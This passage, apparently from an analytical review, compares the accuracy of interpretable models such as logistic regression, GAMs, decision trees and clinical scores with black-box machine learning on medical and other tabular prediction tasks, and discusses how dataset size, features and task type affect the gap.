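The clearest recent result in favour of black boxes concerns death after abdominal surgery. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Logistic Regression for Postoperative Mortality Prediction* (Escandón-Villalobos, Elguezabal-Rodelo and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies with a total of 372,343 patients. Each study had tested machine learning and logistic regression on the same patients. The review used one machine-learning model from each study, usually the study's designated main model, to avoid favouring machine learning by picking the best of many. Random forests and gradient boosting were the most common algorithms.

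Machine learning had an AUC 0.058 higher than logistic regression for predicting death within 30 days (95% interval 0.013 to 0.102) and 0.051 higher for death within 90 days (95% interval 0.008 to 0.094). Both gaps are more than twice the typical gap between linear models and boosted trees on TabArena.

The reviewers rated five of the 11 studies as at high risk of bias and six as unclear, mainly because the studies described their model-building poorly, lacked external validation or might have fitted chance patterns. The gap is also almost exactly the size that Christodoulou and colleagues found in comparisons at high risk of bias, which was 0.34 on the log-odds scale, or about 0.05 in AUC. But the surgical gap could have other causes. Complications of surgery may well involve interactions that a plain regression misses, and eight of the studies used logistic regression without any penalty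 on its weights, which makes it less reliable when deaths are rare. Without a study at low risk of bias, nobody can tell how much of the gap is real.

After stomach cancer surgery, the place where the surgeon rejoined the gut sometimes leaks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* includes only models tested on patients from outside the data used to build them, a stronger test than most studies provide. The two machine-learning models averaged 0.846 and the four regressions averaged 0.775. A difference of 0.07 would be substantial, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the comparison included only six models, tested on different patients.

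Additive models do not always match random forests either. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of model on four public healthcare datasets. A random forest had the best average rank by F1, ahead of an EBM, two versions of gradient boosting and a neural network, so they used it for the rest of their study. The average rank doesn't show how far behind the EBM was.

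Most of the black boxes in these reviews are random forests, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. If results on hospital data are similar to those on TabArena, using a tabular foundation model instead would widen the gap by about another 0.02.

### Logistic regression against boosted trees in surgery

Kowadlo, Mittelberg and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of 'Patient Optimizer' (POP) algorithms for predicting surgical risk*, used data from 11,475 admissions for elective surgery at an Australian teaching hospital. They built a logistic regression and an XGBoost model for each of eight outcomes. For each model, they added features one at a time until all were in use, then kept the set with the highest AUC. They tested the models by repeatedly training them on a random resample of the admissions and scoring them on the admissions left out.

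| Outcome | Cases | Logistic regression (AUC) | XGBoost (AUC) | XGBoost minus regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay (three groups) | – | 0.822 | 0.841 | +0.019 |
| Any complication | 4,351 | 0.747 | 0.755 | +0.008 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 941 | 0.622 | 0.610 | −0.012 |
| Kidney failure | 505 | 0.883 | 0.869 | −0.014 |
| Arrhythmia | 341 | 0.831 | 0.794 | −0.037 |
| Delirium | 303 | 0.873 | 0.827 | −0.046 |
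| Heart failure | 116 | 0.878 | 0.835 | −0.043 |
| Death in hospital | 41 | 0.914 | 0.866 | −0.048 |

Logistic regression had the higher AUC on six of the eight outcomes. XGBoost led only on the two with many cases, and it fell further behind almost steadily as cases became rarer, as one would expect if boosted trees need more data. The individual differences are uncertain. With 41 deaths, for example, the confidence intervals for the two AUCs (0.777 to 0.943 and 0.811 to 0.956) largely overlap. On kidney failure, XGBoost did better on another reasonable measure, which gave more weight to the patients at highest risk.

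Here, logistic regression predicted deaths better, by almost as much as it trailed in the surgical review. A hospital planning to predict surgical risk could find published support for either type of model, and would learn more by fitting both to its own records.

In two other studies, regression did as well as black boxes or slightly better. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* compared models that predict death within eight years among older adults with a combination of heart, kidney and metabolic disease. Cox regression, which models the time until an event by giving each feature a weight, had an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.760 for boosted trees, 0.759 for a random forest and 0.750 for XGBoost. These differences were not significant, but the Cox model's predicted risks were also closest to the actual outcomes, and the researchers chose it as their final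 model.

The other study, *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury*, predicts kidney damage from the contrast dye that doctors use to image the heart's arteries. It reports that XGBoost had only a limited advantage over a logistic regression with the same eight variables, and suggests that so few variables left few complex interactions to find. It also cites a meta-analysis on acute kidney injury in which the apparent gains from machine learning depended on study quality, the type of validation and the choice of comparator.

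### HIV treatment in Uganda

*Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* (Namaganda, Gennatas and colleagues, 2026) examined calibration as well as ranking, using the records of 33,384 people in treatment at 11 centres run by The AIDS Support Organization. The aim was to predict, before the next blood test, which patients still had a high level of virus (6.4% did). The 20 features included the current drug regimen, how reliably the patient took it, and any history of tuberculosis.

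Four models were trained on 80% of the patients and tested on the other 6,677. One was an elastic net, a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets some to zero.

| Model | AUC | PR-AUC | Brier score | PR-AUC on later records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.747 | 0.234 | 0.055 | 0.112 |
| Elastic net | 0.750 | 0.237 | 0.055 | 0.113 |
| Random forest | 0.758 | 0.248 | 0.055 | 0.148 |
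| XGBoost | 0.760 | 0.241 | 0.063 | 0.136 |

The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) suits rare outcomes. If a clinic flags patients in order from the highest predicted risk to the lowest, the PR-AUC is roughly the average share of flagged patients who have the problem. A model that ranked patients at random would score 0.064 here. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the patient has the problem, 0 if not), so lower is better. Predicting the same 6.4% risk for everyone would score 0.060.

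Namaganda and colleagues concluded that nobody could statistically distinguish the models by their ranking of patients, because the confidence intervals overlapped. Overlap alone is a weak argument. All the models faced the same 6,677 people, and a patient who is hard for one model tends to be hard for another, so the difference between two scores is less noisy than either score. Its standard error is

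SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the AUCs of both the forest and the elastic net. With the correlation of 0.6 assumed in the surgical review, the 95% margin around the forest's lead of 0.008 would be ±0.021. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be ±0.011. Both margins are larger than the lead, so the conclusion holds for this test, although the forest may still be slightly better.

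In practice, the two models would have led to similar decisions. If a clinic could follow up only about 5% of patients, the forest would flag 325 people, 110 of whom had a high viral load. The elastic net would flag 334, 102 of whom had a high viral load. The forest would find eight more of the 432 people in the test set with a high viral load.

XGBoost had the highest AUC, but Namaganda and colleagues rejected it because its predicted risks were worse than giving everyone the average. The poor calibration probably arose because the researchers counted each patient with a high viral load 14.6 times to make up for the rarity of the outcome. This weighting inflates the predicted risks. A model that fitted the weighted data exactly would turn a true risk of 6.4% into about 50%, though the actual distortion was much milder.

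This makes the study weaker evidence against boosted trees than it first appears. Correcting for a rare outcome in only one of the methods is one of the five sources of bias that Christodoulou and colleagues checked for. Removing the weight, or rescaling the predicted risks afterwards without changing their order, would probably have fixed most of the problem. The study still offers a useful lesson about calibration, because XGBoost would have ranked first on AUC alone.

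The regressions compared less well with the forest on harder tests. When the researchers trained on earlier records and tested on later ones, every model's PR-AUC fell sharply, probably because Uganda had moved most patients to a newer class of drugs between the two periods. The forest's lead over the elastic net grew from 0.011 to 0.035. The researchers also left out each of the 11 centres in turn and tested on it. The elastic net's AUC dropped to 0.439 at one centre, which is worse than chance, while the forest's never fell below 0.639. These results have no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much was luck, but they suggest that models that tie on a random split may not perform equally well in a different place or period. The researchers kept both models, with the elastic net as the clinical baseline and the forest as the main machine-learning model.

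### Decision trees in intensive care

Single decision trees have done worse than regression in medicine. *Machine learning can accurately predict pre-admission baseline hemoglobin and creatinine* (Dauvin, Donado and colleagues, 2019) has the most detailed comparison, which includes both CART trees and trees optimized as a whole.

Patients often arrive in intensive care with anaemia or poor kidney function, and without earlier blood tests doctors cannot tell whether the problem is new. Patients who have had anaemia for months usually tolerate it better than those who have just developed it, and may not need a transfusion. The researchers used data from the first two hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient's haemoglobin had already been low before admission, and whether a kidney problem was acute. For comparison, they also used a simple rule that assumed the earlier value was in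 the same category as the one on admission.

| Task (number of patients) | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression | Optimal tree | CART | Same as admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier haemoglobin below 10 g/dl (6,139) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| The same, only patients below 10 on admission (1,553) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Earlier haemoglobin below 8 g/dl (6,139) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
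| Acute kidney injury (4,643) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| The same, only patients with high creatinine on admission (1,719) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

On the first task, the optimal tree's AUC was within 0.01 of the black boxes'. That task was easy, since a single question about the admission value gave an AUC of 0.78. On the other four tasks, the optimal tree trailed the better black box by 0.08 to 0.24. Logistic regression never trailed by more than 0.05, and it was ahead by 0.03 in predicting haemoglobin below 8.

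Some of these numbers probably understate how well trees can perform. CART could have scored 0.78 by stopping after a single split on admission haemoglobin. It scored 0.66, probably because the tree was grown until it fitted chance patterns. The optimal tree's lead of 0.22 over CART on this task is therefore weak evidence for the value of better search. In the third row, even the optimal tree did worse than the one-question rule. Very few patients had an earlier haemoglobin below 8, and trees that minimize errors handle rare outcomes badly, so a different objective would probably have helped.

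Even without that row, the optimal tree lost 0.08 to 0.13 on the three harder tasks, more than most medical studies report for logistic regression. Poor search alone is unlikely to explain a loss this large, because greedy and optimal trees differ little on general datasets. The loss fits the idea that patients' risks often come from many modest effects that add up, which a tree represents badly. In the study of eight-year mortality, a model that appears to be a single survival tree had an AUC of 0.722, compared with 0.767 for the Cox model.

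The optimal trees were not small either, and the diagrams that Dauvin and colleagues published show only parts of them. Reading the trees still revealed a strange rule in which blood glucose above 450 predicted normal kidney function. Many of the patients with such high glucose were young, and the researchers suspect they were otherwise healthy people with type 1 diabetes.

### Clinical scores

The largest gap in the recent reviews is between machine learning and the scores that cardiologists already use. *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies with 89,143 patients who might have a blocked coronary artery. The machine-learning models had an average AUC 0.09 higher than the traditional approaches (interval 0.05 to 0.13).

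The traditional approaches were mostly established scores such as the Framingham Risk Score and the Diamond–Forrester model, which use a few facts like age, sex and type of chest pain. Their developers had fitted them to other patients, often long ago. A new model can beat such a score because it uses more information, because it was fitted to patients more like those in the test, or because its form is more flexible. Only the last reason has to do with interpretability. In two of the 12 studies, the "machine-learning" model was a logistic regression, so those studies compared two transparent models. Another study compared its model with a group of expert readers rather than a score.

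Averages from the same review can roughly separate these causes. Across all 41 studies, the average AUC was 0.78 for logistic regressions, 0.81 for random forests and 0.82 for XGBoost. These averages come from partly different patients, but they suggest that XGBoost leads a newly fitted regression by about 0.04, less than half its lead over the old scores.

Heart surgery provides a cleaner comparison, because the new models had no more information than the established risk score, EuroSCORE II. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of prediction models in cardiac surgery, includes a study of 227,087 patients in a UK registry. The researchers fitted XGBoost, a random forest and a logistic regression to variables that EuroSCORE II also uses. Although the sample was large enough to suit boosted trees, the AUC for death in hospital was only about 0.01 higher for the new models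 (0.83) than for EuroSCORE II (0.82).

The gap for stomach cancer falls in between. *Gastric cancer survival prediction using artificial intelligence models* reports an average lead of 0.04 for machine learning over conventional methods in five studies. In three of them, the conventional method was TNM staging, which classifies a cancer by the size of the tumour and how far it has spread. Staging leaves out the patient's age and other illnesses, so a simple points score that included them might close part of the gap.

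### The results side by side

Additive models have had the smallest gaps in medicine, at most 0.013 in AUC in the studies described earlier.

The table covers comparisons on the same patients. A positive difference means the black box, or machine learning in general, had the higher AUC. Internal validation means testing on patients from the same source as the training data.

| Source | Patients or studies | Outcome | Transparent model | Black box | Difference in AUC | Validation |
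|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christodoulou and colleagues, low risk of bias | 145 comparisons | Various | Logistic regression | Machine learning, including trees | 0.00 | Mostly internal |
| Christodoulou and colleagues, high risk of bias | 137 comparisons | Various | Logistic regression | Machine learning, including trees | about +0.05 | Mostly internal |
| *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* | 14 studies | Obesity | Logistic regression | Best machine-learning model | +0.01, not significant | Varies |
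| Zhang and colleagues | 90 studies in all | Preterm birth, low birthweight | Best logistic regression | Best machine-learning model | Not significant | Mostly internal |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 studies at most | Stillbirth | Best logistic regression | Best machine-learning model | Positive (p = 0.03) | Mostly internal |
| Escandón-Villalobos and colleagues | 7 studies | Death within 30 days of surgery | Logistic regression | Mostly forests and boosting | +0.058 | Varies |
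| Escandón-Villalobos and colleagues | 6 studies | Death within 90 days of surgery | Logistic regression | Mostly forests and boosting | +0.051 | Varies |
| Kowadlo and colleagues | 11,475 | Eight surgical outcomes | Logistic regression | XGBoost | −0.048 to +0.019 | Internal, resampling |
| Namaganda and colleagues | 33,384 | High HIV viral load | Elastic net | XGBoost | +0.010 | Internal, random split |
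| Dauvin and colleagues | 6,139 | Earlier haemoglobin below 10 g/dl | Optimal tree | Forest or boosting | +0.01 | Internal |
| Dauvin and colleagues | 4,643 | Acute kidney injury | Optimal tree | Boosted trees | +0.11 | Internal |
| Guo and colleagues | 89,143 | Blocked coronary artery | Mostly older clinical scores | Mostly boosting and neural networks | +0.09 | Internal and external |
| *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* | 227,087 | Death in hospital after heart surgery | EuroSCORE II | XGBoost and others | about +0.01 | Internal |
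| *Gastric cancer survival prediction using artificial intelligence models* | 5 studies | Survival with stomach cancer | Mostly TNM staging | Machine learning | +0.04 | Varies |
| Caruana and colleagues | 14,199 | Death from pneumonia | GAM with pairs | Boosted trees | −0.008 | Internal, held-out patients |
| Caruana and colleagues | 296,724 | Readmission within 30 days | GAM with pairs | Boosted trees | +0.0002 | Patients from the following year |

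## How does the gap depend on dataset size, features and task?

In the medical comparisons, black boxes ranged from 0.05 worse to 0.06 better than logistic regression in AUC. Luck and flawed studies explain part of that spread, but datasets also differ in how much a flexible model can gain from them. To judge in advance how much that might be, a hospital can look at how many patients its dataset has, how the features describe them, and what the model has to predict.

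### Too rigid or too few patients

A model can predict poorly on new patients for two reasons. It may be too rigid to match the true relationship, as when logistic regression fits a straight line to a risk that stays flat until age 60 and then climbs. Training on more patients does not fix this. A model may also be flexible enough but have too few patients to learn from, so it fits chance patterns in the data. This error shrinks as patients are added.

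Suppose a simple model has an error rate of 0.20 + 2/n after training on n patients, and a complex one has 0.17 + 20/n. The constants contain the deaths that nobody could predict from the data, plus the cost of any rigidity. The fractions are the cost of learning from a limited sample. The two error rates are equal when

0.20 + 2/n = 0.17 + 20/n, so 18/n = 0.03 and n = 600

With fewer than 600 patients the simple model predicts better, and with more the complex one does. Now add a GAM with an error rate of 0.175 + 6/n:

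| Patients | Simple model | GAM | Complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.220 | 0.235 | 0.370 |
| 600 | 0.203 | 0.185 | 0.203 |
| 2,800 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.172 |

The GAM has the lowest error on datasets of 160 to 2,800 patients. A researcher who compared only the simple model and the complex black box on 2,000 patients would report a gap of 0.02 in favour of the black box, although the GAM is readable and has lower error than both.

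### Events per variable

When an outcome is rare, even a large dataset can contain little information about it. Statisticians therefore use events per variable, which is the number of cases in the rarer class divided by the number of candidate features. A dataset of 10,000 patients with 50 deaths and 20 candidate features has only 2.5 events per variable.

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) used this measure in *Modern Modelling Techniques Are Data Hungry*. They took the features of real patients with head injuries or head and neck cancer, simulated the outcomes, and trained five kinds of model on increasingly large samples. Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines were still unstable at more than 200, and their AUCs on the training patients greatly overestimated their performance on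 new patients. They concluded that these methods may need over ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression.

By that standard, most clinical studies had too little data for black boxes. The median study in Christodoulou and colleagues' review had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate features. If a tenth of those patients had the outcome, the study had 6.6 events per variable. Reaching 200 events per variable would take 3,800 patients with the outcome, or 38,000 patients in total. Kowadlo and colleagues' surgical data fit this pattern, since XGBoost fell further behind logistic regression as the outcome became rarer.

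The tenfold figure probably exaggerates the problem, though, because the test was based partly on optimism, the difference between a model's AUC on its training patients and on new ones. A random forest nearly memorizes its training patients, so its optimism stays high even when it predicts new patients well.

*Random Forest versus Logistic Regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018), a larger study on real outcomes, compared the two methods on 243 datasets, with the forest at its default settings. The forest was more accurate on about 69% of them, and its AUC was 0.041 higher on average. Its lead was largest on datasets with many features relative to the number of rows, where the crossing curves suggest the simple model should win. This is probably because the logistic regression had no penalty on its weights. With 100 features and 200 rows, an unpenalized regression also fits chance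 patterns. A linear model is simple only if it has few weights or their size is constrained.

### Small tables and pretrained models

Both of those studies are now dated, because they compared models that learn everything from a single table. A tabular foundation model has already been pretrained on many other tables. In the invented example, pretraining would leave the constant at 0.17 but might cut the penalty for a limited sample from 20/n to 4/n. The complex model would then overtake the simple one at 67 patients instead of 600.

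Results from BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets, suggest that something like this has happened. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced the suite, compares 11 models. Three are foundation models that received no tuning. The other eight each appear in default, tuned, and tuned-and-ensembled versions, for 27 entries in total. On each dataset, the researchers rescaled errors so that the best entry scored 0 and the worst scored 1.

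| Training rows | Datasets | Entry with the best average rank | Average rescaled error of the foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 52 | TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 0.18 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model) | 0.14 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP (ordinary neural network) | 0.21 |
| Over 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP (ordinary neural network) | 0.53 |

The foundation models did best on small tables, where simple models should win according to the old rule. They fell behind only above 100,000 rows. The 0.53 partly reflects substituted scores, because two of the three models could not run on tables that large and the researchers used the scores of a default random forest instead. But TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3, which did run on them, also fell far behind. Several of the researchers develop TabPFN or TabICLv2, so they had little reason to exaggerate the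 foundation models' weaknesses, although one also helped to develop RealMLP.

This matters for medicine because about three quarters of BeyondArena's medical datasets have fewer than 1,000 rows. A hospital with data on 400 patients can no longer assume that logistic regression is the most accurate model just because the dataset is small.

The table does not, however, show how large the gap is for readable models in general. BeyondArena's only readable model is linear (logistic regression, for classification). It has no EBM, decision tree or points score, so it does not show whether a GAM would have been about as accurate as TabICLv2 on 400 patients. Averaged over all sizes, the tuned and ensembled linear model had an improvability of 26.3%, compared with 19.4% for the random forest and 12.7% for LightGBM. On a dataset where the best AUC is 0.90, these figures correspond to AUCs of 0.864,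 0.876 and 0.885, so the linear model is about 0.02 below boosted trees, as it is on TabArena.

The average hides large differences. Counting all their versions, linear models came first on the equivalent of six datasets and random forests on only two, although the forests had the better average rank. A forest is rarely the best model and rarely terrible, while a linear model can be either. Individual results from *Beyond IID* show how little the number of rows says about the gap. All three kinds of model in this table are tuned and ensembled, and the scores are AUCs:

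| What the model predicts | Rows | Features | Linear | Random forest | Best boosted trees | Boosted trees minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, from gene activity | 187 | 22,215 | 0.776 | 0.744 | 0.760 | −0.016 |
| Return of breast cancer | 286 | 9 | 0.692 | 0.672 | 0.697 | +0.005 |
| Customers leaving a phone company | 5,000 | 19 | 0.825 | 0.919 | 0.924 | +0.099 |
| Fraudulent job advertisements | 17,460 | 17 | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.990 | +0.024 |
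| Whether an employee gets access to a resource | 32,769 | 9 | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.882 | +0.028 |
| Loan default (Home Credit) | 1,224,927 | 711 | 0.847 | 0.831 | 0.872 | +0.025 |
| Credit card default (American Express) | 1,249,605 | 189 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.945 | +0.003 |

The two smallest datasets also have the smallest test sets, and their scores varied by about 0.05 between random splits, so their true gaps could be zero. The two largest have almost the same number of rows, yet the gap is eight times as large on one as on the other. Dataset size limits how much a flexible model can learn, but even a large dataset may contain no patterns that a linear model misses.

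Linear models are not always readable. Nobody can follow the lung cancer model's sum of 22,215 gene weights, and a version with ten genes might be much less accurate.

### Columns that already mean something

Rudin's claim that simple models do as well as complex ones applies "after preprocessing". That condition matters because a new feature can help a simple model more than a complex one. For example, doctors diagnose acute kidney injury partly from a rise in creatinine to at least 1.5 times its earlier level. Suppose a table has one column for the earlier value and another for the current one. A decision tree can split on only one column at a time, so it has to approximate the rule with a series of cut-offs, such as whether the current value is above 1.2 when the earlier one was below 0.8. If an analyst adds a column for the ratio, the tree needs only one split. A random forest already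 comes close to the rule by averaging hundreds of trees, so it gains much less from the new column and the gap between the two models shrinks.

In *Scalable and Accurate Deep Learning with Electronic Health Records* (2018), Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues trained neural networks on almost everything in patients' electronic records, including doctors' notes. At one hospital, the networks predicted death during the stay with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for an early-warning score based on a few vital signs and laboratory values. A logistic regression with features that the researchers had summarized from the full record reached 0.93, so the networks' lead was 0.02 over the regression and 0.10 over the score. Most of their apparent advantage therefore came from their data, including information that the score didn't use. However, the regression had far too many features for a doctor to read.

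Repeated measurements need this kind of summary most. A patient in intensive care may have 60 heart rate readings, and the American Express dataset has a series of monthly records for each customer. *Beyond IID* replaced the customer's identifier with 50 summaries of that customer's records, such as the average, lowest, highest and most recent value of a column. With these summaries, the linear model came within 0.003 of boosted trees. The paper does not report how the linear model would have done without them, but across a group of datasets of this kind the summaries helped more often than not, though TabPFN-2.6 did better without them. A doctor can also understand a summary like "highest lactate in the past day".

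### Codes and text

Diagnosis codes, drug codes and postcodes can take thousands of values. A logistic regression gives each code its own weight, and most codes are too rare to estimate one well. CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, replaces each code with the average outcome of other cases that have it, adjusted so that rare codes stay near the overall average. In the employee access data, where most columns are codes of this kind, CatBoost scored 0.028 higher than the linear model, while the random forest scored 0.026 lower. So accuracy on such data depends more on how a model handles codes than on whether people can read the model. An analyst could give a logistic regression the same averages, or group 10,000 diagnosis codes into 50 families of disease.

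In BeyondArena, having a column with more than 50 categories no longer had a significant effect on how well foundation models ranked after adjustment for dataset size. Foundation models looked weak on the 30 datasets with such a column, where CatBoost had the best average rank, but 43% of those datasets have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. It is similarly hard to attribute the gap to any one property of a table, because the properties tend to occur together.

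Text is harder for readable models. *Beyond IID* used a language model to turn each text column into 32 numbers, none of which has a meaning a person could name. On the job advertisements, the linear model had an AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.990 for boosted trees, and a person could not interpret its weights on those 32 numbers. Converting text into named features, such as "the note mentions a fall", would make the model readable but takes more work. On datasets with long texts, an older method based on word frequencies usually gave more accurate predictions than the language model did, although this was tested only with linear models and two kinds of tree ensemble.

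### Curves and interactions

For a fixed set of features, the accuracy gap depends on the shape of their effects. Logistic regression loses no accuracy if risk rises steadily with each feature, but it misses the thresholds, curves and interactions that a GAM with pairwise terms can capture.

In TabArena's classification results, when the best AUC is 0.90, the EBM's curves and feature pairs together add roughly 0.02 to the AUC of the linear models, and everything else that boosted trees can express adds only about 0.004. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, detailed curves alone added about 0.01 to the AUC.

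These figures suggest that curved effects are common in real tables and that strong interactions among three or more features are rare, though individual tables can differ. On the phone company's customer data, the linear model's AUC trailed by 0.099. The comparison didn't include a GAM, so it is unclear whether modeling curves would have recovered most of that gap or whether the customers' decisions depend on combinations of features.

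### More than two outcomes

Almost all the medical comparisons concern yes-or-no outcomes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* left out datasets with more than two classes, partly because some interpretable methods cannot handle them. An analyst can split a three-way prediction into several yes-or-no ones, but then each interpretable model becomes several. A GAM for low, medium and high risk needs a separate set of curves for each class or for all but one. There are also fewer cases of each class to learn from.

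For these tasks BeyondArena uses log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the class that turned out to be correct. Taking e to the power of minus the log loss turns it back into a typical probability for the correct class:

| Task | Rows | Classes | Linear | Random forest | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health risk in pregnancy | 1,014 | 3 | 46% | 65% | 69% |
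| Dementia status | 370 | 3 | 54% | 52% | 51% |
| Ancestry from DNA markers | 635 | 10 | 19% | 21% | 25% |

The gap is enormous for pregnancy and absent for dementia, so the number of classes alone does not determine its size. The pregnancy result may also be misleading, because the public file contains many identical rows, which help any model that can memorize individual cases. In the medical study by Kowadlo and colleagues, XGBoost had its largest lead (0.019) on length of stay, the only outcome with three classes. But length of stay also had far more usable cases than the rare complications, so the number of classes may not have contributed to that lead.

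### Rare outcomes, diagnosis and prognosis

Rare outcomes leave few events per variable, which should favour simple models. BeyondArena offers weak support for the related idea that boosted trees do better against foundation models when the rarer class makes up a smaller share of the data. The correlation was only −0.21 and was no longer significant after correction for testing several properties.

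Credit card fraud is an extremely rare outcome, making up only 0.17% of transactions in one well-known dataset. *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (Mohammad, 2025) reports F1 scores on this dataset of 0.847 for XGBoost and 0.821 for a random forest. A logistic regression that gave extra weight to fraud caught over 92% of the fraudulent transactions but raised more false alarms. The study used only a tenth of the data, and each of its three test sets had about 16 of the roughly 49 frauds, so one missed fraud changes the share caught in a test set by about six percentage points. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether black boxes handle rare outcomes better.

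The gap might also depend on whether the task is diagnosis or prognosis. A diagnosis concerns something already present, which the features may reflect directly, while a prognosis concerns a future event that depends partly on chance. This difference does not give a simple rule for the gap, as two breast cancer datasets show. One asks whether a lump is cancerous, using measurements of cells under a microscope. Mohammad reports an accuracy of 97.0% for logistic regression and 96.8% for a random forest. The other asks whether treated cancer will return, and the AUC is 0.692 for the linear model and 0.697 for the best boosted trees. Neither dataset has a meaningful gap. The diagnosis is easy enough for a linear boundary to separate nearly all the cases, while the features in the second dataset contain so little information about relapse that a flexible model can hardly improve on a linear one.

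None of the comparisons described so far separated diagnosis studies from prognosis studies, and the individual results for the two overlap. XGBoost was about 0.04 ahead of logistic regression in Guo and colleagues' averages for diagnosing blocked coronary arteries, while machine learning led by 0.058 in predicting death within 30 days of surgery. Variation in study quality could easily explain the difference between those two leads.

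### Patients from an unseen hospital

Many published models are tested on new patients from the hospitals that supplied their training data. A buyer wants to know how well the model will work in a hospital that contributed no data, which is a harder test. BeyondArena has 18 datasets with "grouped" tasks, in which no group appears in both the training and the test data. A group can be a hospital, a country, a customer or a patient with several visits.

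The foundation models did worse on grouped tasks. *Beyond IID* ranked 28 entries on each dataset and related the best foundation model's rank to eight properties of the data. Grouping worsened that rank by 5.9 places, and having more than 100,000 rows worsened it by 8.0. No other property had a significant effect. The dementia data are a small example of the grouping pattern. The groups there are probably people with repeated visits, and all three foundation models did worse than the linear model.

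It is unclear whether simple models transfer better between hospitals. Both flexible and linear models can learn patterns specific to one hospital, such as a certain test being ordered only for the sickest patients, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. A linear model then extends them in a straight line to patients unlike any it was trained on. In Namaganda and colleagues' HIV study, the elastic net did worse than chance at one unseen centre, while the random forest stayed above chance at all of them. BeyondArena has too few grouped datasets (18) to settle the question. An ordinary neural network, RealMLP, had the best average rank on them, but only 5% of the pairs of entries differed by more than chance could explain.

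### Can anyone forecast the gap?

Two large studies on the PMLB collection seem to disagree about whether a dataset's properties predict how well models will do on it. One compared small transparent models with black boxes on 90 datasets. It used a regression to relate many properties of each dataset to the gap, and found that some of them predict it.

Two of the significant properties measure how poorly a straight boundary separates the classes. The gap was larger when the separation was poor. This makes sense because one of the three kinds of transparent model was linear and the other two were limited to seven leaves or rules.

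Another significant property was a noise ratio, which the gap decreased with. Its usual definition is

noise ratio = (H − I) / I

H is the average entropy of the features, a measure in bits of how much their values vary, and I is the average information that a feature carries about the outcome. If the average feature has 2 bits of entropy, of which 0.1 concerns the outcome, the ratio is 1.9 / 0.1 = 19. "Noise" here means irrelevant variation in the features, such as a column of patient numbers, not chance in the outcomes. Both kinds of model did worse when the ratio was high, but the black boxes' performance fell more, possibly because they used irrelevant features. The researchers advise trying black boxes when noise is high and the data need complex modelling, which is odd because their own regression links noise to a smaller gap.

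*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about classification. It described each of 79 datasets by eight properties, including the number of rows, the number of features, the balance between the classes and how often a case's nearest neighbour has a different outcome. It then used a random forest to predict from these properties how much better one interpretable model would do than another. The forest's R² was rarely above zero, so its predictions were usually no better than guessing the average difference every time. Grouping the datasets by which models did well on them revealed no clear clusters either. The only visible pattern was that logistic regression moved up the ranking, and ordinary decision trees moved down, when a single feature separated the classes well.

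The two results are compatible because the studies predicted different things. The 90-dataset study predicted how far the best small transparent model trails the best black box. The second study predicted which of seven interpretable models would perform best, with no black box in the comparison. A dataset property may indicate that a straight line will fail without indicating whether a tree, a GAM or a nearest-neighbour method will succeed. The eight properties in the second study also do not include a direct measure of how well a straight boundary fits, which was the most intuitive predictor in the first. For numerical outcomes, the second study did include a measure of linearity, and its forecasts worked much better.

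The positive finding is also weaker than it looks. The study tested many properties on only 90 datasets, so a few would probably have seemed significant by chance. It did not check whether its regression could predict the gap on datasets it had not used. Its transparent models were also very small. An EBM may fit a curved boundary well when a seven-leaf tree cannot, so the regression may not predict the gap for the interpretable models most likely to close it.

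Mohammad proposes choosing a model based on dataset properties, mainly a linearity score, which is the accuracy of a linear support vector machine divided by that of a nonlinear one. Forests and boosted trees were not significantly better than logistic regression on breast cancer diagnoses (score 0.97) or a noisy diabetes dataset (0.89). On heart disease (0.82), XGBoost classified 86.7% of patients correctly and logistic regression 81.4%, a significant difference. Mohammad therefore recommends forests or boosting when the score is below 0.85.

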